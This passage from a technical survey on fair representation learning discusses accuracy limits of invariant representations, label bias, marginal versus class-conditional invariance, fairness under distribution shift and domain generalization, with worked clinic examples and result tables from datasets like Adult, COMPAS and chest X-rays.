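| 2 | 100 ill people | 100 ill people |

Each digit is equally common in both groups, so the code has marginal invariance. A doctor who sees a 0 or a 2 knows the patient's condition. A doctor who sees a 1 knows only that the patient is ill if in group 1 and healthy if in group 2, and the code hides the group. That leaves one bit of uncertainty about each patient coded 1. These patients are a fifth of the total, so the average loss is the 0.2 bits in the formula. The invariance requirement forces this loss even though the encoder's input determines who is ill.

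Zhao and colleagues also analyzed the opposite extreme, a representation that keeps everything about Y. It must reveal at least I(A; Y) about the group, which in the clinic is only 0.047 of the 1 bit needed to identify the group. An encoder that starts from a code that keeps everything about illness and reveals only this minimum must lose 0.2 bits about illness to hide those 0.047 bits. An engineer can reach any compromise on the straight line between the two codes by choosing between them at random, and better compromises may exist.

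For numerical outcomes with squared error, they found that removing the last traces of the attribute reduces accuracy the most. If the correlation between A and Y is ρ, a Z that explains none of the variance in A can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance in Y. With a correlation of 0.3, that ceiling is 91%, and letting Z explain just 1% of the variance in A raises it to 96%. Encoders can reach these ceilings when the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. This supports Parikh and colleagues' aim of keeping a small amount of group information rather than none, at least for anyone who doesn't need a guarantee against malicious users.

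Requiring class-conditional invariance as well as marginal invariance reduces accuracy much further. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, when base rates differ, a representation with both carries no information about the outcome.

These limits all concern a known outcome. Engineers who practise concept erasure edit the representations of a finished model and often don't know what anyone will predict from them. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a limit for this case. Here X is the original representation, such as a language model's numerical summary of a text, and Z is the edited one. If Z reveals nothing about A, then

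I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The term on the right is the uncertainty about X that remains once you know the group. Suppose there are four equally likely representations, x₁ and x₂ in one group and x₃ and x₄ in the other. Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits, but only 1 bit once you know the group, so H(X | A) is 1. An eraser reaches the limit by giving x₁ and x₃ one new code and x₂ and x₄ another. More generally, if X determines the group, as the proof assumes, then H(X | A) = H(X) − H(A). An eraser that reaches the limit therefore loses at most 1 bit of information about X when the attribute has two groups.

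A particular task may depend on the one bit that is lost. If the outcome is positive for x₁ and x₄ only, the pairing above destroys all information about it, whereas pairing x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃ preserves it. Someone who erases the attribute without knowing the task can't tell which pairing to choose. The limit can be reached only if the groups' distributions are rearrangements of each other. Otherwise the paper's method uses some randomness to map both groups onto a common distribution, and loses more information. On artificial data with matching distributions, the method reached the limit. On GPT-4 representations of online comments, it removed most information about religion, and a model's error in predicting how toxic the comments were rose only slightly.

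### If the labels are wrong

The most direct objection to these results is that they all measure accuracy against Y, the label in the records. Wick, Panda and Tristan argue in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that researchers blame biased labels for unfair models, then use the same labels to judge how much making a model fairer reduces its accuracy.

Suppose that 300 people in the clinic's group 2 are actually ill, but doctors recorded only 100 of them as ill. A predictor that finds every ill person flags 300 people in each group and satisfies parity. Scored against the records, it makes no errors in group 1 and is wrong for 20% of group 2, exactly as much error as the theorem requires. The theorem still holds, but the predictions counted as errors correctly identify ill people whom the doctors missed.

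Since nobody has the true labels for a real dataset, Wick and colleagues simulated the bias. In one experiment they took COMPAS, a dataset on re-offending from a Florida county, and treated its labels as true. They sampled it so that both groups had the same base rate, then corrupted the labels to disadvantage one group. Models trained with a penalty for unequal rates did worse than ordinary ones when scored on the corrupted labels. They did better when scored on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of corruption.

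This depends on the "we're all equal" assumption, that the true base rates are the same. In experiments that skipped the sampling step and left the base rates of COMPAS unequal, fairness at first reduced accuracy even on the true labels, and helped only once the corruption was severe enough. So the argument works where there is good reason to think a recorded difference is mostly an artefact, as with arrests under uneven policing. It is much weaker for a disease whose rates really differ. The experiments also used a penalty on a classifier's predictions rather than a trained encoder, though the point about scoring applies equally to both.

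Later work suggests that biased labels deserve this much attention. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative harmed fairness considerably more than removing members of the group from the training data did. Biased labels can also hide the harm when the model is evaluated on them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to outline regions of face photographs. As label bias rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured on the biased labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured on clean labels.

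Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, take the labels as correct and attribute the trade-off to the features. In their example, unqualified people in the privileged group average 0 on an exam and qualified people average 4. In the other group the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam is worse at separating qualified from unqualified people. All scores have a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other, which wrongly fail 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified people. Lowering the second pass mark to 2 equalizes these rates, but it raises that group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

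On a better exam, in which unqualified people in the second group also averaged 0, a pass mark of 2 would be both fair and optimal. Dutta and colleagues prove that such an ideal distribution always exists. This is a weaker reply to the trade-off than it sounds, because the proof constructs a distribution for which the fair rule is optimal but gives no reason to think that the real distribution resembles it. Their example also concerns equal true positive rates, not marginal invariance.

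Their practical advice is more useful: collect more information about the group that the features describe badly, which is the opposite of removal. They prove that an additional feature improves the separation if and only if it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In the example, a second test on which the averages were 1 and 2 would cut the group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

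### If the baseline is weak

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which model researchers compare against. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, consider training data in which one group has a smaller share than it has in the population where the model will be used. ("Representation" in their title means a group's share of the data.) Ordinary training then gives that group too little weight, and a fairness penalty may improve accuracy only because it restores some of that weight.

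Their remedy is to fix the weights first. Giving each group its share of the target population is right on average, but it is unstable when the training data contain few members of a group. They therefore give the scarce group a weight somewhere between the two shares:

weight = (1 − γ)·(share in the target population) + γ·(share in the training data)

They choose γ by testing on held-out data. In one experiment on Adult, women made up 5% of the training data and 50% of the test data. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 74.8% and training with a parity penalty reached 76.2%, so the penalty seemed to improve accuracy by 1.4 points. But the reweighted model without the penalty reached 77.5%, 1.3 points more than training with the penalty. The 74.8% is puzzling because the same paper reports 82.3% for ordinary training with the same number of examples and only 1% women.

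In the main experiments, the parity penalty still reduced accuracy after the correction. With 10% women in the training data, it lowered the reweighted model's accuracy on Adult from 83.1% to 78.5%. The loss on COMPAS was about as large. Asiaee and Aryan warn that a badly weighted baseline can also make the accuracy loss from fairness look larger than it is, but on Adult the correction slightly increased the measured loss because it improved the baseline by 0.3 points.

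The 4.6 points on Adult, which they call the true price of demographic parity, are better read as an upper limit. Half of the people in their test data were women. On such data, with the base rates that Zhao and Gordon report, predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 79% of the time and satisfy parity exactly. The penalized model, a logistic regression on five numerical features, did no better. Zhao and Gordon gave their network many more features, and at weight 5 it came within 0.032 of parity while the average of the two groups' error rates rose by only one point.

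## The case that no fixed representation stays fair in every population

The limits on accuracy all apply to a population that stays the same. Lechner and colleagues asked what a representation's designer can still guarantee when the population or the task changes. They concluded that building a representation that is fair in general is "basically a futile effort".

### A population that defeats any rule

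For any decision rule that does not give everybody the same answer, and any division of people into two groups, there is a population in which the rule violates demographic parity as badly as possible. Constructing that population takes three steps.

1. Find a person in one group whom the rule accepts and a person in the other whom it rejects. Such a pair always exists. The rule accepts someone and rejects someone, and if those two belong to the same group, anyone from the other group got a different answer from one of them.
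2. Form a population in which half the people are like the first person and half are like the second.
3. The rule now accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the parity gap is 1.

With code M from the clinic example, this population could consist of ill people from group 1 whose digit is 1 and healthy people from group 2 whose digit is 0.

A vendor can build such a rule on any representation that takes at least two values, so no useful representation guarantees demographic parity in every population. Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds. The exception is a rule that is always right, which satisfies equalized odds in every population.

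The parity theorem applies as much to a model with no fairness term or a doctor's checklist as to an invariant representation, so it gives no reason to prefer another fixed rule to one built on such a representation. It also relies on extreme populations, such as one where everyone in group 1 is ill and everyone in group 2 is healthy. No clinic expects that, and a designer mostly needs to know how much a realistic change in the population would reduce fairness.

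### When illness becomes more common

Suppose illness in the clinic's group 2 rises from 10% to 30%, while the rates at which ill and healthy people get each digit stay the same. Code M then gives the following results.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 200 of 300 | 100 of 100 | 300 of 300 |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 of 700 | 100 of 900 | about 78 of 700 |
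| All people flagged | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | about 378 of 1,000 |

The parity gap has grown from 0 to 18 percentage points, though the code has not changed. Both groups now have a base rate of 30%, so a perfect predictor would satisfy parity. Code M has lost parity in a population where parity no longer requires any loss of accuracy.

This can happen even if the vendor is not hostile. A vendor who cares only about accuracy would flag everyone with a 1, because 500 of those 578 people are ill, compared with only 100 of the 1,422 people with a 0.

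Code C, which has class-conditional invariance, does better. It still flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in each group, so it still satisfies equalized odds. It now also satisfies parity, because it flags 310 people in each group.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate their point with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the designer's training data had 10,000 and 20,000. This example is weaker than the theorem because changing only the groups' sizes does not break parity, apart from chance variation among so few applicants. Parity fails if the branch's applicants differ from the members of the same group in the training data.

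### Two tasks in the same population

The other main theorem keeps the population fixed and adds a task. Suppose that a clinic wants to predict both heart disease and lung disease in the same patients, and that the groups' base rates differ for at least one of them. Then no representation can meet all three of these conditions:

- every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for heart disease;
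- every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for lung disease;
- it allows perfect prediction of both diseases.

To see why, suppose that the representation allows perfect prediction of both lung disease and heart disease. A vendor whom the clinic hired to predict lung disease could then report heart disease instead. This classifier satisfies equalized odds only if heart disease is equally common in the two groups among patients with lung disease, and also among patients without it. Likewise, if a vendor hired to predict heart disease reports lung disease, lung disease must be equally common in the two groups among patients with heart disease, and also among patients without it.

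Now count four kinds of patient in each group: those with both diseases, heart disease only, lung disease only, and neither. Each requirement fixes the ratio between two of these counts, and together they fix the proportions of all four. The two groups must therefore have the same mix of patients, and so the same base rate for each disease. (The proof overlooks a trivial exception, which is a pair of tasks that are exact opposites, such as predicting illness and predicting health.)

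Suppose 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 have heart disease, and 20% of each group have lung disease, independently of heart disease. The vendor who reports heart disease in place of lung disease then has a false positive rate of 30% in group 1 and 10% in group 2.

That vendor is also wrong about 38% of group 1 and 26% of group 2. A vendor aiming only for accuracy would report lung disease correctly, which would also satisfy equalized odds. So how much the theorem matters depends on who uses the representation.

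### Three kinds of user

Lechner and colleagues measure fairness differently for each of their three kinds of user:

- For a malicious user, the measure is the largest gap between groups that any classifier on Z can produce.
- For an accuracy-driven user, Z is fair if every classifier with the lowest possible error is fair.
- For a fairness-driven user, Z is good enough if at least one classifier has an error of at most ε and a gap of at most η.

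The two-task theorem concerns only malicious users. The shift theorem is also about malicious users, but code M shows that a user who aims for accuracy can break parity after an ordinary change in base rates.

An extra feature in Z also affects the three users differently. It can only help a malicious user, partly because features that are harmless separately may reveal the group when combined, and a fairness-driven user can always ignore it. For an accuracy-driven user, it can make decisions fairer or less fair, depending on the other features. Suppose the most accurate classifier wrongly flags a third of the healthy people in each group. Adding a blood test that clears only the wrongly flagged people in group 2 makes the classifier more accurate but less fair. If another test had already cleared those in group 1, the new test would make it both more accurate and fairer.

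### Promises for unknown tasks

Lechner and colleagues ended by calling for limits on what a representation can guarantee across tasks. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, derived such limits at about the same time, for a population that does not change. They describe a representation by two numbers. The first, α, is an upper limit on Δ, the statistical distance between the groups. The second, β, measures how badly Z separates positive from negative cases on a given task, and is 0 if it separates them perfectly. They prove that seven measures of unfairness, covering parity, error rates and calibration, all satisfy

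unfairness ≤ C·max(α, β)

where C depends on the groups' sizes and base rates. When base rates differ, α and β cannot both be 0. In the original clinic, β is at least (0.2 − α)/3.2. Tasks with a large β get no useful promise, but Shen and colleagues argue that this matters less, since nobody could predict those outcomes accurately and few people would deploy a model that tried.

This does answer the two-task theorem, because small violations on many tasks may be acceptable even when avoiding violations entirely is impossible. But C can be very large. Suppose that a disease affects 1% of each group, and that Z has one value for healthy people, another for ill people in group 1 and a third for ill people in group 2. Then β is 0 and α is 0.01, yet a malicious vendor can flag every ill person in group 1 and nobody in group 2, giving true positive rates of 100% and 0%. When the outcome is rare,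 a representation that looks almost perfectly fair may therefore guarantee nothing about equalized odds.

Demographic parity is easier to guarantee for unknown tasks. Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2019) proved in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* that a representation shared across several similar tasks carries both accuracy and parity over to new ones. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) gives an algorithm in which the designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a representation on which any vendor's model, even a hostile vendor's, has a parity gap of at most ε on every task. This guarantee does not extend to every population.

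### Limits on how far the population moves

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, asked how unfair a given classifier can become if the population changes by no more than a stated amount. Suppose that only the base rates change, as in the clinic, and that group a's base rate moves by at most bₐ. For two groups, their bound is

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + b₀·|TPR₀ − FPR₀| + b₁·|TPR₁ − FPR₁|

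where TPRₐ and FPRₐ are the true and false positive rates in group a. For code M, the right-hand side is 0.2 × (1 − 1/9), or 0.178, which is exactly the gap that appeared. The bound is too pessimistic when both groups' base rates move in the same direction, because it adds changes that partly cancel.

The more accurate a classifier is, the more its parity gap can change when base rates change. A classifier that guesses at random has equal true and false positive rates, so a change in base rates doesn't affect its parity gap. A perfect classifier's positive rate equals the base rate, so it changes whenever the base rate does. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and a guarantee that fairness will transfer.

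A designer can also use the bound to guarantee a limit on the parity gap, even for hostile vendors. The two rates never differ by more than 1, so if a representation starts with exact marginal invariance, no vendor's parity gap can exceed b₀ + b₁ after the change. For example, a designer who can rule out movements of more than 5 percentage points in either group can guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, which is a weak guarantee but far below the worst case of 100 points.

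A second bound covers populations where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of a positive outcome for a given input does not. Let qₐ be the share of group a that the classifier accepts, and let ωₐ be the factor by which each input becomes more or less common in the group. Then

change in qₐ ≤ √(qₐ(1 − qₐ)·Var(ωₐ))

For code M, qₐ is 0.2. If ωₐ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of a group that M flags can move by up to 20 percentage points. Decisions that accept about half of a group are the most sensitive.

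Chen and colleagues tested both bounds on about 1.6 million US census records, with income above $50,000 as the outcome and sex as the sensitive attribute. When they applied models from 2014 to people in the same state in 2018, the change was mostly in the outcome. The base-rate bound overestimated the growth of the parity gap but gave the right order of magnitude. When they applied models from one state to another, the change was mostly in the inputs, and the parity bound was useful only for some thresholds.

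### Training on several populations

A designer with data from several hospitals can do more than calculate the damage in advance. Researchers in domain generalization train models on several source populations so that they work in a new one from which they have no data. Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, extended this approach to equalized odds. They bound the gap between groups in a new population Q by the sum of three terms:

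1. the average gap in the source populations;
2. a constant times the distance from Q to the nearest source, measured on the inputs X;
3. a constant times the largest distance between any two sources, measured on the representation Z.

Each distance compares people who have the same outcome and belong to the same group. Training can reduce the average gap and the distance between sources. The designer cannot control the distance to Q and does not know it until data from Q arrive. This distance can be large for the populations that Lechner and colleagues construct, so the two results do not conflict.

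Pham and colleagues also show that the equalized odds gap is exactly the same in Q as in the sources if Q is a mixture of the sources and Z has the same distribution in every source among people with the same outcome and group. For example, Q could be a new hospital whose patients are a 60–40 mix of those at two training hospitals. Accuracy also transfers to such a mixture if the sources have the same overall base rate and Z has the same distribution in all of them among people with the same outcome.

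This condition compares populations with one another, whereas class-conditional invariance compares groups. Code M meets it in any set of clinics that differ only in base rates, so its unequal error rates would stay the same from clinic to clinic, but it could lose parity. A suitable representation always exists, but only because random noise qualifies, and the theorem does not guarantee one that is useful for prediction.

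To approximate the condition, the team first trained a network to convert an image from one population into a matching image from another, leaving the outcome and group unchanged. They then trained the encoder to give the original and converted images similar representations, with added penalties for errors and unfairness. Their main test was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, with sex as the sensitive attribute and four age bands as the populations. They trained on three bands and tested on the fourth.

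For each method, they varied the weight on fairness, plotted error against unfairness with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the curve, where smaller is better. With error based on the AUC, their method had an area of 0.09, compared with 0.56 for ordinary training on the pooled sources with the same fairness penalty. With cross-entropy as the error measure, their method's area was 0.22, only slightly below the best alternative's 0.26. Another method beat theirs in two of the 20 combinations of measures on this task. Because of the rescaling, the areas also don't show how large the remaining gaps were.

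### Bounds in terms of information

Lian, Hu and colleagues, in *Fair Domain Generalization* (2026), criticized the fairness bound of Pham and colleagues because it covers only two outcomes and two groups, and because it compares only the groups' average scores, a weakness it shares with the early prototype method. Their own bound allows any number of outcomes and groups. With S for the source population, it is

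gap in Q ≤ √(k·I(A; Ŷ | Y, S)) + √(k·I(S; Ŷ | Y, A)) + 2·(average distance from Q to the sources)

The first term measures how much predictions reveal about the group among people with the same outcome and source. The second measures how much predictions reveal about the source among people with the same outcome and group. The distance again concerns inputs from an unseen population, and Lian and colleagues call it uncontrollable.

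The factor k is 2 divided by the product of the number of outcome-group combinations and the share of people in the rarest one. It is 2 when all combinations are equally common and 10 in the original clinic, where ill members of group 2 are a twentieth of all patients. The bound can be loose even before the population shifts. For code M in that clinic, the information about the group is 0.047 in natural units, which makes the first term 0.69, while the actual gap, averaged over ill and healthy people, is 0.22. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing what to minimize than for certifying that the gap is small.

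Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so the team used distance correlation instead, a measure of dependence that is 0 only when two quantities are independent. They trained one helper network to recognize the group and another to recognize the source, then froze both. They penalized any dependence between Z and the helpers' representations among people with the same outcome.

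They tested the method on face photographs (CelebA), facial expressions (AffectNet) and online comments (Jigsaw). For AffectNet, they trained on people aged 30 and over and tested on children under 10, with perceived race as the sensitive attribute. The table gives accuracy in the new population, followed by the equalized odds gap, both in per cent.

| Training | CelebA | AffectNet | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
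| Unconstrained | 82.8 / 14.2 | 62.8 / 15.0 | 82.4 / 17.8 |
| Penalty for group information only | 79.4 / 13.8 | 59.4 / 14.8 | 81.4 / 15.5 |
| Penalty for source information only | 89.6 / 13.5 | 69.8 / 15.2 | 87.4 / 18.8 |
| Both penalties | 88.7 / 8.2 | 68.9 / 8.4 | 86.3 / 9.7 |
| Method of Pham and colleagues | 85.4 / 10.9 | 65.6 / 9.8 | 85.7 / 12.3 |

Removing group information within the sources hardly improved fairness in the new population on two of the three datasets. Removing source information as well cut the gap by more than 40% on all three, and accuracy was higher than with unconstrained training. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose each method's trade-off between accuracy and fairness using its results on the new population, which an engineer would not have in advance.

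The method needs training data from at least two source populations, with everyone's outcome, group and source recorded. It also assumes that the new population has the same sensitive attribute and the same groups. In *Fair Domain Generalization with Heterogeneous Sensitive Attributes Across Domains*, Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025) object that this assumption is often unrealistic, since one place may require fairness by sex and another by race.

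The best number of sources is less clear. When Lian and colleagues divided the same age range into two, three and five bands, the gap fell slightly, from 8.8% to 8.4% and then 8.1%, though differences this small could be chance. Pham and colleagues rotated X-rays by different angles to imitate misaligned machines, keeping the total number of training images fixed. Their method did best with two sources and worst with three. They suspect that an extra source brings the training data closer to the new population but makes it harder to find a representation that matches across all the sources. Variety may matter more than number. In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) prove guarantees for both fairness and accuracy in new populations if the training populations are diverse enough.

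## The case for matching groups within each outcome

When illness became more common in the clinic's group 2, code M lost its parity but code C kept its equal error rates. Code C has class-conditional invariance, meaning that its distribution is the same in both groups among people with the same outcome. Researchers who prefer this condition to marginal invariance point out that it lets groups with different base rates have different distributions of Z. It therefore allows perfect prediction, because a code that flags every ill patient and nobody else satisfies the condition in any clinic.

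The condition still limits how much Z can reveal about the group. Both groups are mixtures of the same two distributions, so the difference between them is

Pr(Z = z | A = 0) − Pr(Z = z | A = 1) = (π₀ − π₁)·[Pr(Z = z | Y = 1) − Pr(Z = z | Y = 0)]

The statistical distance Δ between the groups is therefore at most the gap in base rates. In the original clinic this gap is 0.2, so nobody could correctly guess a patient's group from such a code more than 60% of the time. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, proved the corresponding limit for decisions: no predictor built on Z has a larger parity gap than a perfect predictor. Code C's gap is 14 percentage points, compared with 20 for a perfect code. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) adds a separate cap on the correlation between Z and the group,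 for designers who want Z to reveal less.

### Which invariance secures which kind of fairness

When base rates differ, marginal invariance not only guarantees demographic parity but also rules out equalized odds, and class-conditional invariance does the reverse. To see why, write the share of group a that receives a positive prediction as

qₐ = FPRₐ + πₐ·(TPRₐ − FPRₐ)

If both groups have the same error rates, then q₀ − q₁ = (π₀ − π₁)·(TPR − FPR). With unequal base rates, this difference is zero only when TPR equals FPR, meaning the predictor flags ill and healthy people at the same rate and is useless.

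When illness is more common in one group than in the other, calibration by group conflicts with both kinds of invariance. A calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, but marginal invariance gives the score the same average in both. Under class-conditional invariance, a given score multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor in each group, so it corresponds to a higher frequency of illness in the group where illness is more common, unless it determines the outcome with certainty.

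Parikh and colleagues derive these conflicts from known theorems about the fairness criteria. The table assumes that base rates differ and that the predictor does better than chance.

| | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance | Guaranteed | Impossible | Impossible |
| Class-conditional invariance | Impossible | Guaranteed | Impossible unless predictions are perfect |

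### Training with one adversary per outcome

Zhao and colleagues train the encoder against two adversaries. Adversary c₀ guesses the group of people with a negative outcome, and c₁ guesses the group of people with a positive outcome. The loss is

L = B(Ŷ, Y) − λ·[ B(c₀, A among Y = 0) + B(c₁, A among Y = 1) ]

B is the balanced error, the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. As in earlier adversarial training, the adversaries learn to lower their errors while the encoder learns to raise them. Since B is intractable to minimize directly, training instead uses a standard smooth loss that weights each class by the inverse of its frequency.

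Using balanced error for the outcome has a purpose of its own. Under equalized odds, the groups' overall error rates differ by

|err₀ − err₁| = |π₀ − π₁|·|FPR − FNR|

where FNR is the false negative rate. For code C this is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points (13% in group 1 and 11% in group 2). A predictor with a small balanced error has a small FPR and a small FNR, so the difference between them is small too.

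On the Adult census data, men's and women's error rates differed by about 12 points under every other method in the comparison. The new method almost eliminated this gap at the highest λ, but the sum of the two error rates rose. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income, so balanced error gives each high earner about three times the weight of a low earner, and the model makes more false positives. On COMPAS, where 47% of people re-offended, the new method lost less accuracy than the others as λ increased.

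Splitting people by outcome leaves few to compare. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In their training data, 30% of patients had pneumonia, and women made up 90% of those patients but 10% of the healthy ones, so a training batch of 64 contains about two men with pneumonia. When they penalized differences between the sexes within each outcome, the differences measured in training poorly predicted those on test data.

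They got better results by weighting each patient by

weight = Pr(Y)·Pr(A) / Pr(Y, A)

and matching the sexes as whole groups. A man with pneumonia gets a weight of 6.6 and a woman with pneumonia gets 0.38, so in the weighted data pneumonia is equally common in both sexes. This version came closer to equalized odds than direct matching did, although in theory it does not guarantee it. The weights themselves become erratic if base rates are very skewed.

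### When base rates change

Suppose that the base rates differ between the original population P and a new population Q, but that the outcome looks the same within each group:

P(X | Y, A) = Q(X | Y, A)

Class-conditional invariance then survives the change, and marginal invariance generally does not. The proof has three steps.

1. The encoder is fixed, so among people with the same outcome and group, Z has the same distribution in Q as in P.
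2. Class-conditional invariance compares only these distributions. If they matched across groups in P, they match in Q.
3. Marginal invariance compares whole groups, which are mixtures weighted by the base rates. If group a's base rate moves from πₐ to πₐ′, its distribution changes by (πₐ′ − πₐ)·[Pr(Z = z | Y = 1, A = a) − Pr(Z = z | Y = 0, A = a)]. Unless this change is the same in both groups, the match is lost.

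Code C flagged 310 people in group 1 and 170 in group 2 before illness rose in group 2, and 310 in each group afterwards. It reached parity only because the base rates had become equal. If illness in group 2 had fallen from 10% to 5% instead, code C would flag 135 people there, and the parity gap would widen from 14 to 17.5 percentage points, though the error rates would stay equal.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that this stability holds for any fixed classifier, even one with a different threshold for each group. Under the same assumption, each group's true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC stay the same in the new population. Differences in error rates between groups therefore also stay the same, so a classifier that was unfair in this sense before the change is just as unfair after it.

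They also prove that a classifier with better-than-chance predictions in each group can satisfy parity at two different sets of base rates only if the changes are in exactly the right ratio:

(π₀′ − π₀) / (π₁′ − π₁) = (TPR₁ − FPR₁) / (TPR₀ − FPR₀)

Code M would keep its parity if illness rose by four percentage points in group 1 for every three in group 2. With illness rates of 34% and 13%, it would flag 22.7% of each group. If both base rates doubled, however, it would flag 40% of group 1 and 29% of group 2. Asiaee and Aryan remark elsewhere that parity also survives if both base rates change in the same proportion, but this does not follow.

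On artificial data, the equalized odds gap of their classifier stayed at about 0.03 for every change in base rates they tried, while the parity gap ranged from almost 0 to over 0.2. They can restore parity by estimating each group's new base rate from unlabelled data, correcting the scores and choosing new thresholds. On a version of Adult resampled to base rates of 15% and 40%, this reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 but lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. This method requires knowing each person's group, and on the artificial data it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

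Parity and equal true positive rates protect against different changes in the population. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that a classifier satisfies parity exactly when its overall share of positive predictions stays the same however large each group is, provided that nothing changes inside the groups. The groups have equal true positive rates exactly when the overall true positive rate stays the same whichever group the ill people come from. Code M catches 67% of ill people if they all belong to group 1 and 100% if they all belong to group 2, while code C catches 80% in both cases.

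All the guarantees for error rates depend on each outcome looking the same within each group when the population changes. Makar and D'Amour consider this plausible when the outcome causes the input, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. It is less plausible when the input causes the outcome, as when a model predicts heart disease from environmental risks. If the air in one group's neighbourhoods becomes more polluted, its healthy members are exposed to more pollution, and a model that uses pollution levels will flag more of them. Asiaee and Aryan built their datasets to satisfy the assumption, so their experiments don't show how often it holds.

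### A comparison on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks. The tabular datasets were Adult, a Dutch census (predicting high-level occupations), Communities and Crime (predicting whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime), Taiwanese credit records (predicting default) and COMPAS. The X-ray tasks were detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The sensitive attribute was race in COMPAS, the Black share of the population in Communities and Crime, and sex in the other five.

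They used two versions of the reversible encoders of Balunović and colleagues, one that matches whole groups and one that matches groups within each outcome. On the X-rays they also tried adversarial training, but a probe could still recover sex with an AUC of about 0.95. On the tabular data, they trained five kinds of probe for each setting, from logistic regression to neural networks, and reported the best one. They ran each probe on everybody and again on people with the same outcome.

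In the main comparison, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, in both the training and the test data. In the Dutch census data, this left base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men. Each cell gives the results, averaged over three runs, for unconstrained training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order.

| Task | Task AUC | Probe AUC | Probe AUC within outcomes | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
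|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.85 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.73 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
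| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.98 / 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The Dutch results fit the theory best. Marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the task AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Class-conditional invariance kept the AUC at 0.89 and the equalized odds gap at 0.03. Marginal invariance also made sex slightly easier to recover among people with the same outcome. To hide a difference in base rates, the encoder must give some people with low-level occupations in one group the same codes as people with high-level occupations in the other.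 This makes the groups' codes differ within each outcome.

Parity accounts for only part of the fall in AUC to 0.71. When the team matched the groups' scores instead of their whole representations, the parity gap was just as small, but the AUC was 0.81.

The case against marginal invariance is weaker on the other tasks. Marginal invariance reduced the equalized odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, though by less than class-conditional invariance. On the X-rays, a medium-strength marginal penalty did about as well as the strongest class-conditional one. The equalized odds gaps were 0.019 for edema and 0.010 for cardiomegaly with the marginal penalty, compared with 0.016 and 0.014 with the class-conditional one, and the task AUCs were almost identical. An engineer could therefore get nearly equal error rates across groups from marginal matching, but would have to measure those error rates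 to find the right penalty strength.

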